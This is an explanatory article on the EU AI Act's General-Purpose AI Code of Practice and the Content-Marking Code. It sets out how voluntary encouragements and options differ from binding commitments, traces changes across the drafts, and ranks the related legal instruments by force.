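# Voluntary supplementary content in codes of practice for general-purpose AI

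## What is a code of practice for general-purpose AI, and what in it is voluntary?

A code of practice under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act, adopted in 2024) sets out practical steps AI companies can take to show that they meet certain duties in the Act. Companies choose whether to sign it. There are two such codes. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 10 July 2025 (the GPAI Code) covers the models behind products such as ChatGPT. The Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content of 10 June 2026 (the Content-Marking Code) covers the marking and labelling of AI output. Both codes contain commitments that signatories make, along with passages that recommend or permit a step without committing anyone to it. There is also further guidance about the codes. Voluntary supplementary content, or optional content for short, is text of this kind, which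 a signatory may decline to follow without breaking a commitment.

### The duties behind the GPAI Code

A general-purpose AI model can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many different products. The AI Act places duties on its provider, meaning the company or person that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market. Under Article 53, all providers must keep technical documentation and supply it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. They must also give downstream providers, the companies that build on the model, the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the duties to keep technical documentation and inform downstream providers, unless their models pose systemic risk.

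The Act defines systemic risk as large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Article 55 also requires providers of these models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate their systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against attack. The experts who drafted the safety part of the GPAI Code said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under Article 55, and warned that the computing threshold might soon cover hundreds of models. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial online edition by one of the drafters, reproduces their statement with the full text of the Code.

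Article 55 requires a provider to mitigate systemic risks, but it does not list the tests to run or set an acceptable level of risk. The duties are this broad partly because lawmakers wrote them in haste. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, and lawmakers added them after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, largely in the closing negotiations. There were also good reasons to keep the duties general. Detailed rules on model testing would soon be out of date, and general ones let providers look for efficient methods and let the authorities respond to unforeseen problems. The drawback is that a provider cannot tell from Article 55 alone how much testing is enough.

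Codes of practice are the Act's main way of addressing that difficulty until a harmonised standard (a European technical standard with a stronger legal effect) exists. They entered the Act in the same late negotiations, after France, Germany and Italy argued in November 2023 for mandatory self-regulation instead of untested rules. Article 56 requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate the drafting of codes, and to aim for them to cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The Office may invite providers to help draft them, and civil society, academics and other experts may support the process.

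Once a code is finished, it needs an adequacy assessment, which officially establishes that it properly covers the duties it addresses. The AI Office and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, originally shared this task. Since July 2026 the Commission has carried it out, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made this change and also abolished a second, more formal route for the Commission to approve a code. Providers had a reason to cooperate because the Commission could have laid down common rules itself if no adequate code had been ready by 2 August 2025.

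### Drafting and timetable

Thirteen independent experts appointed by the AI Office led the drafting, which began in July 2024. The European Commission counted more than 1,400 participants from industry, academia, civil society, rightsholders and the member states. The experts drew on over 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. The Commission published their three drafts on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. The second draft was nearly twice as long as the first and attached key performance indicators to its commitments, but the final text has no such indicators. The final text appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the deadline in Article 56 and about three weeks before the duties began to apply.

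The main dates since then are these:

- On 1 August 2025 the Commission and the Board published their findings that the GPAI Code was adequate.
- On 2 August 2025 the duties took effect for newly released models. For the first year the AI Office promised leniency towards signatories: it would treat one that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith, and would help it to reach full compliance.
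- On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained its enforcement powers. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.
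- On 2 August 2027 the period of grace ends for older models, meaning those already on the market before 2 August 2025.

### Chapters and layers

Separate groups of experts wrote the three chapters of the GPAI Code, so they differ in style and format. Two law professors wrote the Copyright chapter in dense legal prose. The Transparency chapter includes a form to fill in. The Safety and Security chapter, by far the longest, has its own glossary and four appendices.

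| Chapter | Providers concerned | Duty in the AI Act | Commitments | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | All | Documentation, Article 53(1)(a) and (b) | 1 | 3 |
| Copyright | All | Copyright policy, Article 53(1)(c) | 1 | 5 |
| Safety and Security | Those whose models pose systemic risk | Article 55(1) | 10 | 32 |

The Code does not cover the remaining duty in Article 53, the public summary of training content. The AI Office wrote a separate template for the summary, and every provider must use it, whether or not they signed the Code.

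Each chapter opens with recitals, which are introductory paragraphs that state reasons and guide interpretation but contain no measures. In the recitals of the Safety and Security chapter, for example, signatories "recognise" a precautionary principle and agree that risk management should be proportionate to the risk. The commitments follow, and they set out what a signatory undertakes to do. Each commitment has measures under it, which are the steps for carrying it out. Measures are usually worded "Signatories will", though those in the Copyright chapter mostly use "Signatories commit".

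The measures make the Act's general language specific. For example, Commitment 9 of the Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and Measure 9.3 sets the deadlines, counted from when the signatory learns that its model was involved: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Similarly, the Act requires a copyright policy, and Measure 1.3 of the Copyright chapter commits signatories to using web-crawlers that follow robots.txt, the file in which a website's owner states what automated visitors may collect.

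The technical appendices to the Safety and Security chapter list four risks that every signatory to the chapter must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation. They also set out when a provider may treat a new model as no more dangerous than an earlier one, how to evaluate models, and how to secure a model against theft. Attached to the Transparency chapter is the Model Documentation Form, on which a provider can record a model's architecture, training data, energy use and other details in one place.

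### Two senses of "voluntary"

The Commission calls the GPAI Code a "voluntary tool", which refers to the decision to sign. A provider may decline to sign, as some have, but the duties in Articles 53 and 55 still bind it, and it must show the Commission alternative adequate means of complying. A provider may also sign in part. Article 56 lets a company whose models pose no systemic risk limit itself to the Article 53 duties, and the Commission has accepted xAI's signature for the Safety and Security chapter alone, according to the Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

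A provider that has signed the code can still choose whether to follow certain passages. In the first paragraph of Measure 1.1 of the Copyright chapter, signatories commit to describing their copyright policy in a single document. The second paragraph only encourages them to publish a summary of it. A signatory must therefore have the document to carry out the measure, but does not have to publish the summary.

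It is easy to run the two senses together, and official language does not always help. In its answers to common questions the European Commission writes that the Code "does not impose obligations". This is correct in the sense the Commission intends, since the Code adds no legal duties to those in the Act. Somebody who met the sentence on its own, however, could conclude that a signatory is free to treat the whole text as advice. Signing would then mean very little. A signatory undertakes to follow the commitments and relies on them to show compliance, and the AI Office checks whether it does so. (What follows in law from a broken commitment is a separate matter.)

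Summaries of the Code can also present voluntary content as mandatory. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a plain-language summary from artificialintelligenceact.eu, states that documentation "must follow" the Model Documentation Form, and that search engine operators "must ensure" that respecting a website's refusal of AI training does not compromise its indexing. The Code only permits use of the form and only recommends the indexing measure. The summary correctly reports other recommendations, such as the one on publishing a copyright summary, so this looks like a paraphrasing error rather than a different reading of the law. Still, a company that planned its compliance work from the summary would wrongly believe that both measures are mandatory.

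### How to recognise optional content

Optional content in the GPAI Code comes in two main forms. An encouragement recommends a step, usually with the words "Signatories are encouraged to". The measures contain five encouragements, two in the Transparency chapter and three in the Copyright chapter. An option permits a step without recommending it, usually with the word "may". Options also appear in the Safety and Security chapter, where, for instance, a signatory may write a single report for several models if it cannot explain the risk management of one without referring to the others.

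In the GPAI Code, a passage's location doesn't reliably show whether it is part of a commitment or voluntary. Appendix 3 of the Safety and Security chapter specifies the model evaluations that Measure 3.2 requires, including the use of independent external evaluators in most cases, and Appendix 4 does the same for security. Both appendices are parts of a commitment. All five encouragements, which are voluntary, appear in the numbered measures.

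A single measure can contain both required and optional parts. Measure 1.1 of the Transparency chapter requires signatories to have documented every item listed in the Model Documentation Form by the time they place a model on the market, but lets them choose whether to complete the Form itself. A company can therefore keep its own documentation system if it covers every item on the list.

Wording is a better guide, but searching for keywords is not enough. The word "may" often expresses possibility rather than permission, as when the Copyright chapter refers to output that "may infringe" someone's rights. According to the glossary of the Safety and Security chapter, "including" introduces the minimum that a term requires, so a signatory cannot skip an item in such a list. Lists that follow "such as" or "examples of" are illustrations. Measure 5.1, for example, requires signatories to put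 appropriate safety mitigations in place and then gives examples, among them filtering the training data and releasing a model to vetted users first. A signatory may skip any one of these examples as long as its mitigations are appropriate.

A more useful test is whether a signatory could skip the step, put nothing in its place, and still meet every commitment. If so, the passage is optional. By this test the security measures in Appendix 4 are not optional, though they look flexible. A signatory may depart from a listed measure, such as background checks on staff with access to unreleased models, only if it adopts another that achieves the same objective, and it must justify the substitute in its report to the AI Office. A few passages remain hard to classify. For example, updates to that report "should be completed within a reasonable amount of time", and "should" is not the usual wording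 of either a measure or an encouragement. Since the duty to update is firm, the sentence probably sets a loose deadline rather than offering advice.

"Optional content" is an analytical label, and the AI Act has no such category. *Article 56* provides for codes that contain "commitments or measures", with key performance indicators where appropriate, and for regular reports by the participants on how they carry these out. It does not mention encouragements or options. The GPAI Code does not group optional passages under a separate heading either, so a signatory that wants to know which parts it may decline has to read the measures sentence by sentence.

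## Which uncertainties do the optional parts of the 2025 Code address?

Besides its five encouragements, the GPAI Code contains about twenty options, nearly all of them in the Safety and Security chapter. Most of these passages address one of four kinds of uncertainty:

- Some techniques are not yet settled, so a firm rule might pick the wrong one.
- Some wording in the AI Act is unclear, so a provider cannot tell what would satisfy it.
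- Some useful steps go beyond the Act, so a provider may wonder whether it should take them.
- Models, standards and methods will change in ways that the drafters could not foresee.

The table lists the most important passages as worded in Zacherl's edition of the Code. The safety recital numbers follow the *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of that chapter by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI.

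| Chapter | Place | Wording | Purpose | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Measure 1.1 | "may choose to complete the Model Documentation Form" | Offers a ready-made format for required documentation | Unclear wording |
| Transparency | Measure 1.2 | "encouraged to consider whether the documented information can be disclosed" | Informs the public about models | Steps beyond the Act |
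| Transparency | Measure 1.3 | "encouraged to follow the established protocols and technical standards" | Keeps records accurate and secure | Unsettled techniques |
| Copyright | Measure 1.1(2) | "encouraged to make publicly available and keep up-to-date a summary" | Shows rightsholders the company's copyright policy | Steps beyond the Act |
| Copyright | Measure 1.3(3) | "encouraged to support the processes referred to in the first paragraph" | Develops standard ways to refuse AI training | Unsettled techniques |
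| Copyright | Measure 1.3(5) | "encouraged to take appropriate measures" | Keeps websites that refuse AI training in search indexes | Steps beyond the Act |
| Safety and Security | Recital 4 | "may be able to rely on international standards" | Allows for standards that cover the same ground | Future change |
| Safety and Security | Recital 8 | "may nonetheless voluntarily adhere to them" | Lets small firms keep reporting commitments from which they are exempt | Steps beyond the Act |
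| Safety and Security | Measure 3.4 | "may be quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative" | Leaves the form of risk estimates open | Unsettled techniques |
| Safety and Security | Measure 6.2 | "may be staged appropriately" | Lets security grow with a model's capabilities | Future change |
| Safety and Security | Measure 8.1 | "presumed to be fulfilled" | Describes one sufficient way to assign responsibility for risk | Unclear wording |
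| Safety and Security | Appendix 2.2 | "may be considered a similarly safe or safer model" | Reduces the work on models no riskier than earlier ones | Unclear wording |
| Safety and Security | Commitment 7 | "may create a single Model Report for several models" | Avoids repetition | None |
| Safety and Security | Commitment 7 | "may reduce the level of detail" | Lightens reporting for small firms | None |
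| Safety and Security | Measure 7.7 | "may delay providing the AI Office with a Model Report" | Allows up to 15 more business days for the full report | None |
| Safety and Security | Measure 9.3 | "may include them in the report(s) of the first serious incident" | Combines reports on similar incidents | None |

The last four passages save signatories work or time and have little to do with uncertainty. The option to delay a Model Report (the report on a model's risks that a signatory must send to the AI Office) even adds uncertainty. A signatory may use it only if it sends an interim report and the Office considers it to be acting in good faith, and it cannot know for certain in advance whether the Office will.

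Other passages with "may" let signatories choose only how to carry out a required step. Measure 3.5, for instance, requires signatories to give independent evaluators free access to their models after release. Signatories may provide this access over the internet, on their own premises or by publishing the model's parameters.

### Techniques that are not yet settled

EU copyright law allows AI developers to copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved that use. The AI Act requires providers to identify and respect such reservations. Rightsholders can express a reservation in a robots.txt file, which signatories' web-crawlers must obey. But a robots.txt file covers only its own website, so it does not help a photographer whose pictures also appear on other people's sites. A notice embedded in the picture file could travel with the picture,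 but developers and rightsholders would need to agree on a format.

Measure 1.3 of the Copyright chapter commits signatories to obeying notices of this kind only if an international or European standards body has adopted the format, or if the format is technically workable, widely used by rightsholders and generally agreed in talks that the EU facilitates. It also encourages signatories to support these processes and to join "bona fide discussions" with rightsholders. The Code could not commit signatories to a format that nobody had yet agreed on, so it recommends helping to develop one.

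This does little for the photographer, who cannot tell from the Code whether a signatory currently has to obey a notice in a picture file. The encouragement reduces that uncertainty only if the talks succeed, and it comes with no deadline or fallback. A signatory may even have a reason to stay out of the talks, since its commitment to obey a new format of the second kind begins only after general agreement. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) attached an indicator to this encouragement that would have left a record of who took part, by having all but small companies document the standard-setting meetings they attended. It was later removed along with the other performance indicators.

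Measure 1.3 of the Transparency chapter gives even weaker encouragement. It recommends "established protocols and technical standards" for keeping records but does not name any, so a company that wants to follow it must first decide which ones qualify as established.

The option to express risk estimates in words or figures gives providers more immediate help. Signatories to the Safety and Security chapter must estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk they identify. There is no accepted way to quantify, say, the chance that people lose control of a model, so Measure 3.4 allows estimates in words as well as figures. Its examples range from a score of "moderate" to a percentage range combined with a range of damage in euros. A provider can infer that the AI Office will not reject an estimate merely because it contains no numbers, but the Office may still object to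 the method, which must be at least state of the art.

This flexibility will make it hard for outsiders to compare companies, since two of them may mean different things by "moderate". Under the second draft, signatories would have defined their risk tiers (levels of risk that trigger further precautions) on a common fixed scale where possible. The final chapter requires each company's tiers to be measurable, but does not require them to be comparable across companies.

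### Unclear wording in the Act

An annex to the AI Act requires providers to document the computational resources used to train a model, but it is not obvious how much detail they must give. The second draft of the Code broke this item down into the number and type of hardware units, the length of training in days and in hardware hours, the number of operations, and the computation needed for a fixed task once the model is in use. The final Code's Model Documentation Form also breaks down the Act's broad headings.

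Most of the clarity here comes from the required list of items, since only the format is optional. A company that fills in every field of the Form can still easily show the AI Office that it has left nothing out, but it does not know whether each answer is detailed enough. Even after completing the Form, it must supply any further information that downstream providers need and request under Measure 1.2, normally within 14 days.

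The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), by the same experts, introduced the Form to make documentation easier. It also committed signatories to preparing a single document, with a prescribed title, containing all the information in the Form. The final text drops the prescribed title and the single document, and adds the sentence that makes the Form optional.

Measure 8.1 of the Safety and Security chapter contains an option that does more to reduce legal uncertainty, although the word "may" does not introduce it. The Act does not specify who in a company should be responsible for managing systemic risks. Measure 8.1 requires signatories to define these responsibilities clearly at all levels. It then describes an arrangement with four parts and presumes that a signatory which adopts all of them has carried out the measure:

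1. A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, oversees the management of systemic risk.
2. The executives who run research and product development are responsible for managing the risks that their work creates.
3. At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors that work and has no responsibility for the business activities that create the risks.
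4. An internal auditor or similar person, with outside help where appropriate, checks whether the system is adequate and reports to the board or independent body.

A company that follows the described arrangement is presumed to fulfil Measure 8.1. It may organise itself differently, but it then has to show that its own arrangement is good enough. Some doubt remains for companies that follow the description, because the presumption applies only if they adopt the arrangement "as appropriate for the systemic risks" from their models. The presumption also covers only Measure 8.1, so a company with a well-designed risk committee could still fail to mitigate a risk.

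The rules on "similarly safe or safer" models in Appendix 2 address a different gap. A company may release several versions of a model in a year, and the Act does not specify how much fresh evaluation each one needs. Appendix 2 lets a signatory compare a new model with an older one that has already gone through the full assessment, or that was on the market before the Code appeared. The signatory must know the older model well and have no reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable. The new model then qualifies, for a given risk, if it meets three conditions:

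- The signatory foresees no materially different way in which the risk could arise.
- The new model scores no higher than the older one on relevant benchmarks (standard tests) of general and dangerous capabilities, within a negligible margin of error.
- The signatory knows of no other difference that could materially increase the risk.

A model that qualifies for a given risk does not need independent external evaluation for that risk. If it qualifies for every identified risk, the signatory also does not need to update its Model Report every six months.

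These tests are much more precise than the second draft's. That draft encouraged signatories to rely on knowledge of similar models, defined as models so alike that most AI safety researchers would expect them to have very similar risk profiles. A company would have had to guess what most researchers thought or ask the AI Office, whereas it can check benchmark scores more easily. Signatories may also disregard "minor increases" in capability that cause no material increase in risk, but deciding what is material still takes judgement. If an older model that a signatory relies on loses its status as a safe reference, the signatory has six months to find another or complete the work it had skipped.

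### Useful steps that the Act does not require

Article 53 does not require providers to publish their technical documentation. Measure 1.2 of the Transparency chapter encourages signatories to "consider" whether they can disclose it to the public, in whole or in part, so a signatory that considers publication and decides against it has fully followed this encouragement.

The measure confirms that providers can keep their documentation out of public view without breaking a commitment. It is much less useful to the researchers and members of the public who would benefit from publication, because it does not specify which items a company should publish, when, or what would be a good reason to refuse. They also would not know whether a company that published nothing had considered publication.

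The Copyright chapter's encouragement to publish a summary of the copyright policy is more definite, because anyone can check whether a company has published a summary and whether it is up to date. In the second draft this was a commitment, with publication on the company's website as its performance indicator. The third draft turned it into an encouragement, and the copyright experts do not explain why in their introductory note. One possible reason is overlap with the public summary of training content that the Act already requires, since a footnote in the second draft contains a promise to streamline the two.

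The third encouragement of this type concerns companies that run both an AI model and a search engine. A newspaper might hesitate to refuse the use of its articles for AI training if it feared losing visitors from search. The second and third drafts encouraged these companies to ensure that a refusal did not harm the "findability" of the content. The final text encourages them to ensure that respecting a refusal "does not directly lead to adverse effects on the indexing" of the content. This wording is narrower, and it is doubtful whether it covers a newspaper whose articles stay in the index but become harder to find because they drop to the tenth page of results.

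The drafters had reason to be cautious about turning such steps into commitments, because signatories use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, and providers had objected to an earlier draft. In an explanatory box in the second draft, the experts reported complaints that publishing Model Reports was too burdensome and went beyond the Act. They responded by letting companies withhold more commercial information. The final chapter loosens the requirement further and requires companies to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

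Recital 8 of the Safety and Security chapter applies the same approach to small and medium-sized firms and the somewhat larger "small mid-caps". It says that they may be exempt from some reporting commitments and that exempt signatories may keep those commitments voluntarily. A small firm might do this to reassure customers or investors. The recital currently has little application, because the measures do not exempt small firms from reporting altogether. The main relief is in Commitment 7, which lets them give less detail in a Model Report. A firm that gave the full detail anyway would be acting in the spirit of the recital but would not need its permission.

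### Future change

Measure 6.2 of the Safety and Security chapter permits a signatory to introduce the required security measures in stages as a model's capabilities increase. When training starts, a company does not know exactly how capable the model will become or how hard thieves will try to steal it. If the company introduces every measure on the first day, it may spend heavily on protecting a weak model, but waiting until the end of training may leave a powerful model unprotected for months.

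The option confirms that a company need not have everything in place from the start, but it does not link particular measures to particular levels of capability. Measure 6.1 narrows the choice by requiring a signatory to set its security goal with its models' expected capabilities in mind as well as their current ones, so a company that foresees a large jump should prepare before it happens. Commitment 6 also exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. As openly available models improve, the exemption covers more capable models without any amendment to the Code. A company therefore knows fairly clearly when protection must begin, but must judge the later stages for itself.

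Recital 4 of the same chapter covers another kind of change, with Signatories recognising that they "may be able to rely on international standards" where these cover the chapter's provisions. This gives a company some reason to help write standards or to adopt one early. But it gives little assurance that the company could rely on any particular standard, because the recital does not name one or specify who decides whether a standard covers a given provision.

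### What recitals do instead

Most recitals guide how signatories interpret the measures, including the mandatory ones, rather than offering them a choice. Recital 9 of the Safety and Security chapter states that signatories will interpret all commitments and measures in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. It adds that this is especially important because AI develops so quickly.

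Suppose a company used the option to stage security measures to postpone its main protections until a week after training ended, and argued that the measures had still followed the increase in capabilities. The wording of Measure 6.2 might just allow this, but the delay would conflict with the measure's purpose, which is to prevent the theft of dangerous models. Recital 9 gives the AI Office a good basis for rejecting the company's argument. The recital helps with situations that the drafters did not foresee, but it also makes the text somewhat less predictable for companies, which cannot rely on the literal wording alone.

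Recital 6, on innovation, is more favourable to companies that want to try new methods. Under it, innovations that demonstrably achieve equal or better safety by more efficient means "should be recognised as advancing the state of the art". The recital does not exempt anyone from a measure, so its practical effect depends on how much discretion the measure leaves. Where a measure calls for "appropriate" mitigations, the chapter's glossary already allows for innovative methods that go beyond the state of the art, and the recital supports their use. Under Measure 10.1, a signatory that uses such methods must keep a justification for its choice to show to the AI Office on request. Where a measure is specific, the recital gives much less support for departing from it. Measure 7.3, for example, requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and a company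 could hardly omit them because it had found a more efficient way to inform the Office.

Recitals can also make a commitment more demanding. According to Recital 1, appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A company that read only the measures might set itself a lower standard.

Both the innovation recital and the interpretation recital came from introductory material in the drafts. The idea behind Recital 6 began as one of the experts' drafting principles, and they later moved it into the Code itself. The third draft had a common preamble, in which signatories agreed to interpret the whole Code in accordance with guidance from the AI Office. The final Code has no common preamble, and that statement remains only in Recital 9 of the Safety and Security chapter. Two other recitals from the preamble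 have no equivalent in the final text. One described the Code as a possible bridge to a future harmonised standard. The other stated that providers of the most advanced models must assess and mitigate systemic risks even where the Code contains no specific measure. The Act already imposes that duty, so the omission makes little practical difference, though a company that reads only the Code will no longer see the reminder.

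### How the safety chapter lost its encouragements

The second draft of the Code had more than twenty sentences beginning "Signatories are encouraged" in the part that became the Safety and Security chapter, but the final chapter has none. The experts gave their reasons for one of these sentences, which listed safety mitigations for signatories to consider. Some respondents had asked for more detail about which mitigations the Code required, but the field had few solutions known to work. The experts wrote that a fixed set of requirements might become outdated "or worse, actively counterproductive". They preferred to commit companies to the outcome of reducing risk in proportion to its seriousness, and to recommend possible ways of reaching it.

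The final chapter keeps that reasoning but not the encouragements. The table shows what happened to six of them. RAND, mentioned in one row, is a US research organisation that has published a scale of security levels for AI developers.

| What the second draft encouraged | What the final chapter contains |
|---|---|
| Considering six listed kinds of safety mitigation | A longer list of examples, attached to the commitment to implement appropriate mitigations (Measure 5.1) |
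| Promoting a healthy risk culture | A commitment, with examples of what indicates such a culture (Measure 8.3) |
| Using knowledge of similar models to reduce testing | An option with detailed conditions (Appendix 2) |
| Reporting near misses, in which a serious incident almost occurred | No separate commitment, but a report on a serious incident must include connected patterns, such as data on near misses (Measure 9.2) |
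| Sending the Model Report to the AI Office two weeks before release | A commitment to provide it by release, with an option to delay by up to 15 business days (Measure 7.7) |
| Implementing security at RAND level 4 or above if a company expects attacks by states | A security goal that each company sets for itself, taking expected attackers into account (Measure 6.1) |

The changes made some provisions stronger and others weaker. Risk culture became a firm commitment, but permission to report late replaced the recommendation to report early. The list of mitigations kept roughly the same force, since the second draft already committed signatories to mitigating risks and left only the choice of methods open.

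The Code now uses examples for much of what the second draft covered with encouragements. Unlike an encouragement, an example is attached to something a provider must do. A provider that ignores the examples in Measure 5.1 must still describe its own mitigations in its Model Report, but one that ignored the encouragement to report near misses would have had nothing to explain. Providers can therefore choose their own methods, and the AI Office can still check the result.

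### Questions that the Code left to other instruments

Optional content suits questions that companies can reasonably answer differently. It is much less suitable for defining systemic risk, because that definition helps determine which duties a company has. The AI Office raised this problem in an "information box" in the second draft, just before the list of systemic risks. It argued that providers must interpret the concept uniformly, whether or not they had signed the Code, and concluded that some of the draft's criteria and lists of risks "might ultimately be better placed in related AI Office guidelines".

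The criteria and the list of mandatory risks stayed in the Code, in Appendix 1 of the final chapter. The list no longer includes large-scale illegal discrimination, which reduces it from five risks in the second draft to four, though non-discrimination still appears among the examples that signatories draw on when they look for further risks. Under Recital 9, which reflects the Office's concern, signatories settle doubts about Appendix 1 using the Act's definitions and read the whole chapter in line with the Office's guidance. The Office can therefore still clarify the meaning of systemic risk for all providers.

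The Code leaves the question of who counts as a provider to separate Commission guidelines. Many companies fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further for their own purposes, and need to know whether this makes them the provider of a new model, with the duties that follow. The third draft left this question to the AI Office, and the final Transparency chapter refers signatories to the Commission's guidelines, published in July 2025. As a general indication under these guidelines, a company becomes a provider if its modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. An encouragement in the Code would have been a poor substitute, because a company must know whether it has any duties before it can sensibly decide whether to sign.

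For a company that becomes a provider by modifying another company's model, the Transparency chapter addresses only the obligations that follow. According to one of its recitals, the company should have to document only its modification, not the whole model, so it need not describe the other company's training, about which it may know little.

The Act itself provides for the AI Office's mandatory template for the public summary of training content, so the experts could not have made it optional. The copyright chapter's recitals describe its commitments as complementary to the summary. During the drafting, the European Commission itself planned to adopt the template, after discussions with the member states and the European Parliament.

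The Code addresses each of these matters at least in passing. Companies often train on datasets that somebody else has collected from the web, and the drafters gradually removed their guidance on how carefully to check them. The second draft committed signatories to making reasonable efforts to check whether the collector had complied with copyright law. The third draft reduced this to reasonable efforts to find out whether the collector's crawlers had obeyed robots.txt. The final Copyright chapter contains no such measure, nor any encouragement to check, and only notes that copyright law continues to apply to content scraped by third parties.

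The third draft also included an appendix to the safety section with recommendations to the AI Office on reviewing and adapting the Code. None of the final chapter's four appendices contains these recommendations. The experts who wrote the chapter instead repeated their advice in an accompanying statement, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. They called for regular reviews, for example every two years, and for emergency updates in rare and exceptional cases. They also urged the AI Office to keep issuing guidance on how to comply as the technology develops. Because this advice is not part of the commitments and measures, signing the chapter does not oblige a company to accept such updates, and the Office can decide whether to act on the advice.

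## How does optional content differ in law from a commitment and from the AI Act?

Encouragements and options are not binding, so a signatory that ignores one breaks neither its commitments under the code nor the AI Act. A signatory that ignores a measure worded "will" breaks its commitment, but the Commission can fine it only if it has also infringed the Act. Other instruments, including standards, guidelines and a mandatory template, apply to the same companies. They differ in whom they bind and in how strongly following them shows compliance with the Act.

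### The instruments ranked by legal force

The table lists the instruments from strongest to weakest. The ranking is slightly artificial, because a voluntary instrument can still offer strong proof of compliance. For example, no company has to follow a harmonised standard, but following one gives a company more protection than following a code.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What following it proves | What ignoring it costs |
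|---|---|---|---|
| Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act | All providers (Article 53); providers of models with systemic risk (Article 55) | Compliance itself | Fines, and orders to change or withdraw the model |
| Common rules in an implementing act | All providers that the rules cover | Compliance with the duties that the rules specify | In effect the same as infringing the Act |
| Template for the summary of training content | All providers | That the summary has the required form | An infringement of Article 53, with the same fines |
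| Harmonised standard | Nobody | A presumption of conformity with the duties it covers | No penalty, but the provider must show compliance in another way |
| Commitments and measures in a code assessed as adequate | Signatories, through their own undertaking | Helps to show compliance, but not conclusively | Loss of that help and closer supervision; a fine only if the Act is infringed too |
| Commission guidelines | No provider or court | That the company acted on the Commission's reading of the Act | A risk that the Commission will find an infringement |
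| Options | Nobody | That the signatory has kept to the measure, if it meets the option's conditions | Nothing |
| Encouragements | Nobody | Little by itself | Nothing directly |
| Drafters' explanations | Nobody | Nothing, though they help in reading the text | Nothing |

The European Commission's *Article 101*, an official online edition of the provision on fines, gives the ceiling as 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two figures meet at a turnover of €500 million. A provider with a turnover of €100 million therefore risks up to €15 million, and one with €100 billion risks up to €3 billion. The Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and that it did one of four things:

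- infringed the relevant provisions of the Act;
- failed to comply with a formal request for information or documents, or gave incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- failed to carry out a measure that the Commission had formally requested;
- failed to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

The AI Office monitors whether signatories keep their commitments under a code of practice, but breaking a code is not one of the four grounds on which the Commission can impose a fine.

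An implementing act is a binding measure in which the Commission sets out how to apply a law. If the GPAI Code had failed, the common rules replacing it would have taken this form. Article 53 itself directly makes the template for the summary of training content mandatory.

Harmonised standards would give companies more certainty than the Code does. Under Recital 117 of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a provider that complies with a suitable standard should have a presumption of conformity. The Commission would then have to show why that provider still fell short. When the GPAI Code appeared, however, the Commission had not asked the European standards bodies to write a standard for these duties.

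The Commission's guidelines do not bind providers or courts. *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a summary by the civil-society project CADE, describes them as the interpretation that the Commission will use in enforcement. A provider that disagrees with this interpretation can ignore the guidelines and argue its case before the Court of Justice, which has final authority over what the Act means. Few will want to, because the Commission also investigates and fines them. The guidelines also constrain the Commission to some extent, since EU courts expect an authority to give good reasons when it departs from its own published practice.

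Options have somewhat more legal effect than encouragements, because many options relax a step that a signatory would otherwise have to take, whereas an encouragement adds a step that it may leave out. A signatory that skips external evaluation because its new model is "similarly safe" complies with the Code if the model meets the conditions in Appendix 2, and otherwise breaches the measure on evaluation. An option cannot waive a duty in the Act, so a signatory that uses one correctly must still meet Article 55.

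Drafters' explanations, such as the boxes in the second draft and the statements accompanying the final chapters, come last. They can show why a sentence has its present wording, but the experts who wrote them had no power to make law, and the companies did not sign them. Few more will appear soon, because the experts who chaired the drafting groups signed declarations that forbid them to disclose details of the process before July 2030 without the AI Office's written approval.

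### What signing changes

A signatory may point to the Code to show that it complies with Articles 53 and 55. However, the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* reproduces the Code's statement that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". A signatory could carry out every measure and still infringe the Act, for instance if its model posed an unusual risk that the measures did not cover.

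Most of the practical benefit of signing the Code comes from how the AI Office supervises signatories. In its guidelines on providers' duties, the European Commission (2025) promised to focus its enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the Code, and to trust them more because their methods will be transparent. A provider that opts out of a chapter loses this benefit for the duties the chapter covers. Under Article 53(4) of the AI Act, and Article 55(2) for models with systemic risk, a provider that does not adhere to an approved code or follow a harmonised standard must show alternative adequate means of compliance.

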